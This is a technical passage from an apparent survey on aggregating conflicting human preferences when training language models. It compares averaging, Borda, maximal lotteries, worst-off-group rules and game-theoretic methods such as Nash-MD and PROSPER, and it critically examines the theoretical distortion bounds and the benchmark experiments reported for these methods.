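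A Bradley-Terry model estimates how strongly a group prefers one answer from how consistently its members choose it. With a gap of 5 points between A and B, group 1 picks A in 99.3% of comparisons. Multiplying the gap by 0.4 reduces it to 2 points, which corresponds to a rate of 88%. Whether everyone gets A or B therefore depends on how often members of group 1 choose against their own ranking. They may rarely do so because they care a lot, or because they read more carefully than the other groups. If they never do, the best-fitting gaps are infinite, and group 1's influence depends on when the developer stops training.

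A's average reward is only slightly higher than B's (4 versus 3.67), but reinforcement learning magnifies small differences, so the model may still answer A almost every time.

### Counting votes

Voting rules don't count how strongly each group prefers a response, so multiplying group 1's rewards by 0.4 doesn't change the result. If each group always votes for the response with the higher reward, the cycle returns, with the majority preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

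A pooled Bradley-Terry reward follows the Borda rule when all pairs are compared equally often. The rule always gives a ranking, but here the result is a three-way tie. Still, it uses all the comparisons and often finds a compromise. In the colour example from the first section, it chose red, which nobody ranked last, over blue, which two of the five people ranked last.

The main objection to Borda is that the winner can depend on responses that should be irrelevant. Maura-Rivero and colleagues first trained a model with RLHF on the same five people's choices between red and blue alone, and it almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When they added green, which all five people rank below red, the RLHF model switched to red. Near-copies cause the same problem. Suppose the three-group example also includes a response A′ that every group ranks just below A. A now wins 6 individual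 comparisons, C wins 5, B wins 4 and A′ wins 3, so adding a slightly worse copy of A breaks the tie in A's favor. This could easily happen in practice, because a language model often gives several nearly identical answers to the same prompt.

A maximal lottery gives A, B and C a third each, and adding A′ does not change these shares. The average total reward is (12 + 11 + 7)/3 = 10, compared with 12 for always answering A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for this rule, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Their model trained this way kept answering blue after they added green. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for ranking options can satisfy all of its conditions together. They cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing a mix of options that satisfies a randomised version of those conditions. If people who are forced to choose between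 equally good responses pick at random, the lottery is the same as if they had been able to declare a tie.

The main objection to a maximal lottery is that it protects minorities only when there is a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, Nash learning produces a mix only if no response beats all the others, and that any such mix contains at least three responses. If one response does beat all the others (the Condorcet winner), the model always gives it, however narrow its majorities and however strongly the minority objects.

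A small shift in group sizes can abruptly change the model's answers. Suppose group 1 grows while groups 2 and 3 share the remaining judges equally. When group 1 has 49% of the judges, the maximal lottery gives A 49%, B 2% and C 49%, so group 1 gets its last choice about half the time. At 51%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the model always answers A, which is group 2's last choice. If the model instead picked a group at random in proportion to its size and gave that group's favourite, A's share would rise only from 49% to 51%.

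### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* takes its rule from egalitarian theories of social choice, in which a decision is judged by how the worst-off fare. Training maximises the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In the example, each fixed response gives some group a reward of 0, so the rule requires a mix. Without the penalty, the best mix uses A 20% of the time, B 17% and C 62%, and every group receives an average reward of 2.9. This mix favours C, the response with the lowest total reward. The argument for the rule is that it doesn't let any group, whatever its size, be sacrificed for the others.

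But the rule needs even more information than averaging, because it compares how well off the groups are. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, since adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices. If we add 3 points to each of group 1's rewards, averaging still ranks the responses in the same order, but the best mix for the worst-off group becomes 14% B and 86% C.

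The table shows how such changes affect each rule.

| Rule | Original rewards | Group 1's rewards × 0.4 | Group 1's rewards + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | A | B | A |
| Borda | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Worst-off group | A 20%, B 17%, C 62% | A 46%, B 21%, C 33% | B 14%, C 86% |
| Maximal lottery | A third each | A third each | A third each |

Multiplying group 1's rewards by 0.4 makes A lose under averaging but more than doubles A's share under the worst-off rule, because group 1 now appears to need more help. A group that could influence its measured rewards would therefore gain by exaggerating them under averaging and understating them under the worst-off rule.

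Groups with equal rewards can also be treated unequally. An average reward of 2.9 is 73% of the most that group 3 could get, but only 29% of the most that group 1 could get. Brodkey and colleagues raise a related objection to a method that minimises the largest training loss of any group, which is that a group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best result it could have had.

### How much welfare can a rule lose?

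In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost by working from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the model always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

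In this model, each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. These assumptions put all users on a common scale. The bounds apply when the number of comparisons grows without limit, even if each user supplies only one.

The smallest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user is

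D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. As people choose more reliably, D grows roughly as k/2, because we can't infer the strength of a preference from choices without errors.

The shape of the logistic curve causes this loss. With k = 4.6, a utility advantage of 0.1 raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 61%, but an advantage of 1 raises it only to 99%. Comparisons therefore give mild preferences too much weight. Suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can tell which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other response is 0.08. This population has no preference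 cycle, so the loss comes entirely from the missing information about preference strength.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the optimal guarantee D. Let t = k/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at equal utilities, and c = σ(k) − 1/2 its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Because the curve flattens, every user satisfies

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ t × u(x) − c × u(y).

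A model at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the model with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses gives

0 ≤ t × (average utility of the Nash model) − c × (average utility of the best model).

The best model's average utility is therefore at most D = t/c times the Nash model's. For standard RLHF, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, so their upper bound is D². The table gives the bounds for k = 4.6.

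| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Limiting how far a model can drift from its starting point can make RLHF choose a worse response. Suppose 5% of users value response B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while 95% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B, but the starting model almost never produces it, so the drift limit leaves training to choose between A and B. Their rewards depend almost entirely on how they fare against C. B beats C slightly more often than A does (5.9% against 4.8%), so RLHF picks B, whose average utility is 0.05, over A, whose average utility is 0.19. Nash learning picks A, which beats B 68% of the time. If the sampling of pairs is correlated, RLHF's distortion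 has no upper limit for a given k.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training. According to Brodkey and colleagues' summary, the distortion of this version grows only in proportion to k if both responses in every comparison are sampled independently from the starting model. In this setting, Nash learning is better than this version of RLHF by at most a constant factor. These figures are for the worst case, and the loss for a typical population may be much smaller.

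### Do these bounds cover known groups?

Gölz and colleagues do not analyze a reward conditioned on known groups. Their users are unlabelled and may each supply only one comparison, so a developer cannot group them and fit a reward to each group. Labels would make a big difference in the example with the special response. Separate Bradley-Terry rewards would show that the 19% prefer it by 4.6 points, while the 81% prefer the alternatives by only 0.46, so the special response has the highest average reward across all users.

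That works because everyone in a group has the same utilities. If members of a group disagree, a single reward for the group has the same weaknesses as a single reward for the whole population, and the bounds apply to each group separately.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee for Nash learning to known groups that may overlap. Overlap is a problem because a user in several groups still receives only one answer, and training a separate model for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K models. Their method instead keeps one mix of responses and one weight for each group. It draws a user's answer from a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups, and each new comparison updates all of those groups. The final model averages the blends from all rounds of training.

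With enough data, the distortion is at most D for every group at once, relative to the best fixed mix for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The bound improves when the members of a group agree. If they share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

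Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were all respondents and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured welfare on people they had left out of training. In a second test, they used ratings from a language model, which played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group in each run.

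| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning without groups | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal shares, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, serving all four equally often protected the worst-off group better than either of the two methods that ignored groups. Those methods raised average welfare across all respondents but lowered it for several subgroups. Giving every option an equal share did badly in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

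Knowing the groups clearly helped in both tests, although Brodkey and colleagues had deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average. But every trained method in their table learns from pairwise win rates. They did not include a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to each group, so the results do not show whether a conditioned reward model would have done as well.

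## How much does game-theoretic training add beyond conditioned rewards?

Game-theoretic training replaces the score used in ordinary reward training with a pairwise preference model, and it trains the language model against an opponent instead of toward a fixed target. Either change could explain an improvement, so an experiment that makes both at once is weak evidence for the value of the game.

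### How the training works

In the method of Munos and colleagues, the preference model can start as an ordinary language model, which fine-tuning on human choices then improves. To train the model that will answer users, they have it write a response y while a rival writes a response y′. Training makes y more or less probable in proportion to

P(y over y′) − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y)),

where π(y) and μ(y) are the probabilities of y under the current model and the starting model, and τ sets the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A response therefore becomes more probable if it beats the rival more than half the time, unless the model already produces it much more often than it did at the start.

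The methods differ mainly in their choice of rival. The simplest rival is the starting model, which never changes. In self-play, the rival is the current model, which can play both sides because the game is symmetric. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits Swamy and colleagues with proving that self-play finds the equilibrium efficiently. In Nash-MD, proposed by Munos and colleagues, the rival is a blend of the current and starting models.

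Several experiments use Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In each round, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(η × win rate), where η sets the size of the step. Here is one round for the three-group example, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

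| Response | Old share | Win rate against the old mix | New share, with η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| B | 30% | 45.0% | 25.7% |
| C | 20% | 53.3% | 22.0% |

C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common answer. But as C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, and after that A does. The shares can keep circling around one third each without settling there. The usual theory guarantees only that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, and keeping every past model takes a lot of storage.

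Nash-MD avoids this problem. Munos and colleagues prove that its latest model converges to the equilibrium of the game with the drift penalty included. After T updates, the KL divergence between the model and the equilibrium (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates, although actual convergence may be much faster.

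Each round of self-play follows an ordinary ranking, which in the table is C over A over B. The ranking changes only because the rival changes, so one can think of game-theoretic training as training on a score that depends on the current rival. If the rival never changes, each response keeps the same win rate, and training follows a single ranking even if the preferences are cyclic.

### What it costs to compare responses

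A scalar reward model scores each of K responses once. A pairwise preference model has to evaluate every pair, so the compute it needs grows roughly with K². Its output may also depend on which response comes first, and evaluating each pair in both orders doubles the compute.

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems by reading each response once, on its own. In the simplest version, A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, B gets b₁ and b₂, and

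P(A over B) = σ(λ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)),

where λ depends on the prompt. Exchanging A and B only reverses the sign of the expression inside σ, so the order cannot affect the prediction. Larger versions give each response d pairs of numbers and add up d such terms, each with its own λ. With enough pairs, Zhang and colleagues prove, this formula can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences.

In the simplest version, every response is a point on a circle, and A beats B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Three evenly spaced points therefore form a cycle. With λ = 0.8, each has a two-thirds chance of beating the next, as in the three-group example. If all the points lie within half a circle, they form a ranking instead. If the second number is the same for every response, the formula depends only on the difference between the first numbers and reduces to a Bradley-Terry model.

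The table compares the costs. It includes HRC, the hybrid of a reward score and a cyclic part that Huang and colleagues developed.

| Model | Numbers per response | Readings for 5 responses | Readings for 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 1 | 5 | 64 |
| Pairwise model, one order | – | 10 | 2,016 |
| Pairwise model, both orders | – | 20 | 4,032 |
| GPM | 2d | 5 | 64 |
| HRC | 2d + 1 | 5 | 64 |

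Huang and colleagues measure computation by how many numbers the models produce, which is about 2dK for GPM and (2d + 1)K for HRC. GPM still has to combine those numbers for each pair, but that simple arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with running a neural network.

The simplest GPM also cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. On the circle, all the members would have to lie within half a turn of that response, but points in a cycle always spread over more than half the circle. A second pair of numbers can solve the problem. Huang and colleagues argue that extra pairs are not a general solution, and for any number of pairs they construct a cycle that no additional response can beat. But their proof fixes the positions of the responses in the cycle beforehand. If the model can move them, two pairs are enough for the same cycle, because one pair can represent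 the cycle and the other can put the new response ahead. The proof is therefore a weaker argument for HRC than it first appears.

### Do cyclic preference models produce better language models?

On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report that GPM beat a Bradley-Terry model by 7.4 points with a two-billion-parameter base model and by 1.3 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on similar data and found gaps of only 1.2 and 0.7 points. For the smaller base model, the gap shrank mainly because their Bradley-Terry model scored 79.8% instead of 74.9%. RewardBench's labels, like those of RewardBench 2, contain no cycles.

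The more important test is training a language model on these preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with SPPO and with General Preference Optimization, their own variant, which uses log-odds instead of win rates. They compared GPM with a Bradley-Terry reward 12 times, covering both training methods, two sizes of preference model and three rounds of training. GPM led to a higher win rate on AlpacaEval in all 12 comparisons. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, and on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this, GPM had the lower rate in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, the model trained with GPM wrote answers averaging 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 with the Bradley-Terry reward. Much of GPM's apparent advantage may therefore come from longer answers.

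Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds with each kind of preference model, and HRC did better. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The column headings give the size of the preference model.

| Preference model | AlpacaEval, 2B | Arena-Hard, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
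| None (starting model) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| GPM | 40.3 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| HRC | 43.0 | 43.6 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| HRC with changing weights | 44.8 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 44.7 |

A Bradley-Terry score achieved 70% and 80% of HRC's improvement with the smaller preference models, and 99% and 94% with the larger ones. HRC's lead on RewardBench 2 was similarly small for the larger models. Results on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, were less consistent. With the larger preference models, HRC with changing weights finished at 7.86 out of 10, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model (7.99) and the starting model (8.07).

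All of these trained models used self-play, so the experiment compares preference models and doesn't measure what self-play adds. A Bradley-Terry score can't represent cycles, so the Bradley-Terry row shows what an ordinary score can achieve with the same training method.

The last row uses a schedule that changes the weights of HRC's two parts. In round t, it multiplies the ordinary score by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t (this λ is unrelated to the one in GPM's formula). Huang and colleagues chose λ = 1 and also tried other values with the larger preference model. The table gives the weights for four of them.

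| λ | Weight of the score, rounds 1 to 3 | Weight of the cyclic part, rounds 1 to 3 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.3 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2 |

The best setting gives the cyclic part zero weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight after that. With λ = 2, the cyclic part has the wrong sign in all three rounds, yet the result is only half a point worse than with both parts at full weight. This suggests that cycles contributed little to the improvement.

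The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because the ordinary score and the cyclic part overlap. With λ = −2, the ordinary score has the wrong sign throughout, but the model still finished four points above its starting level. The cyclic part must therefore contain some of the ranking, as its nonzero averages suggested. The differences between settings are also small, and Huang and colleagues report only one result for each.

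Three rounds are also few for a method that is supposed to approach an equilibrium. The convergence proofs for both GPM and HRC apply to the average of the models over many rounds, while the experiments evaluate the latest model. Good benchmark results after three rounds show that the training signal is useful, but not that the model has reached an equilibrium.

### Several criteria and an adaptive rival

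Zhang, Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches to cycles in a method called PROSPER. An AI judge compares responses separately on each item of a checklist, and the model trains against a rival that adapts to it. They think cycles can arise when a judge combines several criteria into one verdict, which the separate comparisons address, or when it is inconsistent on a single criterion, which the rival addresses.

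The goal is a version of the Blackwell winner, which Bhatia and colleagues proposed in 2020. It is the model with the highest guaranteed win rate, whatever the rival and criterion. With only one criterion, it is the equilibrium described earlier, which wins at least half the time against any rival.

With several criteria, that guarantee can fail. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy and B always beats A on brevity. If a model gives each answer half the time, a rival can always answer A and choose accuracy as the criterion. The model ties when it answers A and loses when it answers B, so its win rate is 1/4, counting a tie as half a win. No other mix guarantees more. But if the rival had to choose its answers first, the model could copy them and win half the time on both criteria. Von Neumann's theorem, under which the order of play makes no difference, therefore no longer applies, and self-play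 loses its theoretical basis.

An unrestricted rival could make every model look bad, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues penalise the rival for departing from the starting model. For a given criterion, the strongest rival then produces a response y′ with probability proportional to

μ(y′) × e^(−w(y′)/β),

where μ(y′) is the starting model's probability of producing y′, w(y′) is how often the current model beats y′ on that criterion, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The rival is simply the starting model with extra weight on the responses that the current model has trouble beating. Since a formula gives the rival directly, the developer doesn't have to train a second language model.

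For example, suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and the current model's win rate w is 80% against the first and 40% against the second. With β = 0.2, the rival gives the second response 88% of the time. PROSPER's score for the current model on this criterion is −β ln(average of e^(−w/β)), which is 0.51, between the average win rate of 0.6 and the lowest of 0.4. A larger β would bring the score closer to the average.

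PROSPER calculates this value for every item on the checklist and, for each prompt, trains on the item with the lowest value. A response's score is its win rate on that item against the adapted rival. The training step then changes the response probabilities so that differences between them match differences in score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that if this step is accurate enough, the best model from T rounds comes within about 1/√T of the best achievable value.

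### Fewer cycles, but not none

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether cycles occur in practice by having the model Qwen3-14B judge responses to 100 prompts. The model either gave a single verdict based on the whole checklist or judged each checklist item separately. With enough responses per prompt, both methods often produced cycles and often left no Condorcet winner. Judging items separately reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

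This supports the idea that combining criteria causes some cycles. The rest may come from errors on near ties, which are likely when two responses satisfy a single item equally well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues averaged repeated judgments with the responses in both orders, but they did not compare their cycle rates with the rates the remaining errors would produce.

The two rates are not fully comparable either, because the rate for separate judgments is an average over items. If each of five items had an independent 15% chance of a cycle, 56% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. Splitting the checklist could therefore lower the reported rate while increasing the share of prompts with at least one cycle.

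### Which part of PROSPER produces the gains?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on prompts from real conversations, each with its own checklist. They compared PROSPER with reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), an earlier method in which the judge scores each response separately on every item and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. They also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER, one that keeps the adaptive rival but asks the judge for a single verdict on the whole checklist, and one that keeps the separate items but always uses the starting model as the rival. The table shows the results for the larger model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

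| Method | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Adaptive rival, one joint verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Fixed rival, separate items | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| Full PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The version with a fixed rival is the closest of these to a multidimensional reward model. Each response's score on an item is its win rate against the starting model, so no item can produce a cycle during training. The rule that selects the item on which the model is weakest is the only remaining part of the game. The next table shows how many points each version gained over the starting model, with its share of the full method's gain in brackets.

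| Model and benchmark | Full PROSPER | Fixed rival, separate items | Adaptive rival, joint verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Arena-Hard | 6.8 | 5.2 (76%) | 1.8 (26%) |
| 7B, Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 1.9 | 1.3 (68%) | −2.2 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 18.3 | 14.1 (77%) | 18.2 (99%) |
| 7B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.3 | 8.3 (68%) | 12.9 (105%) |
| 3B, Arena-Hard | 5.4 | 4.5 (83%) | 2.3 (43%) |
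| 3B, Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 5.0 | 4.0 (80%) | 3.8 (76%) |
| 3B, AlpacaEval | 11.7 | 10.7 (91%) | 0.6 (5%) |
| 3B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 8.2 | 7.2 (88%) | −5.4 |

With a fixed rival, the models achieved 68% to 91% of the full gain. The version with a joint verdict, which is closer to ordinary game-theoretic training, did worse than the fixed rival in six of the eight rows. Its results were also erratic, since on AlpacaEval it matched the full method with the larger model but barely improved the smaller one. Such large swings suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues give no margins of error. Arena-Hard has about 500 prompts, so the adaptive rival's 1.6-point lead over the fixed one could be chance. The adaptive rival beat the fixed one in all eight rows, but the rows are far from independent because they describe only two pairs of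 trained models.

The adaptive rival was also weaker in practice than in theory. Each estimate used only two responses from the starting model, so the rival could only shift weight between them. A larger sample might have made the rival more useful but would have required more judgments.

The adaptive rival was not better on every benchmark. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the larger model scored 71.2% before training, 73.8% after training with the fixed rival, and 69.5% after training with full PROSPER, which uses the adaptive rival. In direct comparisons on 500 new prompts, full PROSPER beat the starting model about three quarters of the time, RLCF about two thirds of the time, and both simplified versions more than half the time. But the judge was the same Qwen3-14B that had supplied the training signal, so these comparisons mainly show how well each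 method satisfied that judge.

The comparison with RLCF is the least informative part of the experiment. RLCF's judge scores each response in isolation, while PROSPER's judge compares responses side by side, which may give more accurate information. The RLCF baseline is also uncertain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues retrained it with their own optimiser and describe the result as comparable to the published version, but theirs scored 17.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and the published version scored 28.1.

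Tuning may also have favoured the full method. All versions trained only on the response pairs with the largest differences in score, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose how many pairs to keep using Arena-Hard results. If they made this choice with the full method, its Arena-Hard score has an advantage. AI judges supplied both the training signal and the evaluation, and the language models were small, so the results may not carry over to human preferences or to much larger models.

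Judging also accounted for 93% of the computing time. For each model and each pass through the data, it took about 50 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 800 chip-hours, while generating the responses took 32 chip-hours and training took 24. Using a fixed rival saves little of this time, because the judge still has to compare each response with the starting model's responses on every item. A trained reward model would save much more, because it can score a response without running the judge again.

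### When a fixed rival fails

Training against a fixed rival looked much worse in an earlier experiment by Munos and colleagues. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries.

| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a scalar reward | 99.0% | 50.0% |
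| Fixed rival (the starting model) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Best version of Nash-MD | 98.2% | 59.8% |

The best version of Nash-MD used a rival that gave the starting model a weight of one eighth and the current model seven eighths. It beat each of the 13 other models in the experiment, winning 59% of the time against the self-play model.

Cycles are an unlikely explanation for the failure of the fixed rival. The model trained only to beat the starting model should have been the best at doing so, but every other trained model beat the starting model more often. The problem was probably that once a model wins almost every comparison, the results barely distinguish its best responses from the rest, while comparisons with a stronger rival still reveal differences. A game can therefore help even when preferences form a perfect ranking, because the rival improves along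 with the model. PROSPER beat its starting model only about three quarters of the time, so the fixed rival there may still have provided useful information.

Munos and colleagues warn that their results are not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference. They also used the same settings for all the game-theoretic methods rather than tuning each one. Self-play did not beat RLHF, so Nash-MD's advantage may depend on the particular mixture of policies it trains against.

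There were few preference cycles among the summaries for game-theoretic training to exploit. One cycle appears among the finished models, in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a model that averages its own past versions, and that model beat RLHF. But each majority was about 51%, too close to a tie for this to count as a real cycle.

### The comparison that would settle the question

None of these experiments trains a language model on a reward conditioned on the judge or on a stated context. PROSPER's data would make one such comparison fairly easy. Every judgment belongs to a named checklist item, so a developer could fit a Bradley-Terry score that takes the item as an input. Training on that score while keeping PROSPER's optimiser and item-selection rule would change only the source of the score. If full PROSPER still did better, the advantage would have to come from the adaptive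 rival, from cycles within single items, or from the greater accuracy of side-by-side judgments. A second version with a fixed rival and the original judge would help separate these causes.

A test with human judges would also need a different evaluation. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use one AI judge for all prompts, so their scores don't reflect how well a model adapts its answers to different users, which is the main benefit of knowing the user's group. To detect that benefit, each user, or at least a member of the same group, would have to judge the answers written for that user.
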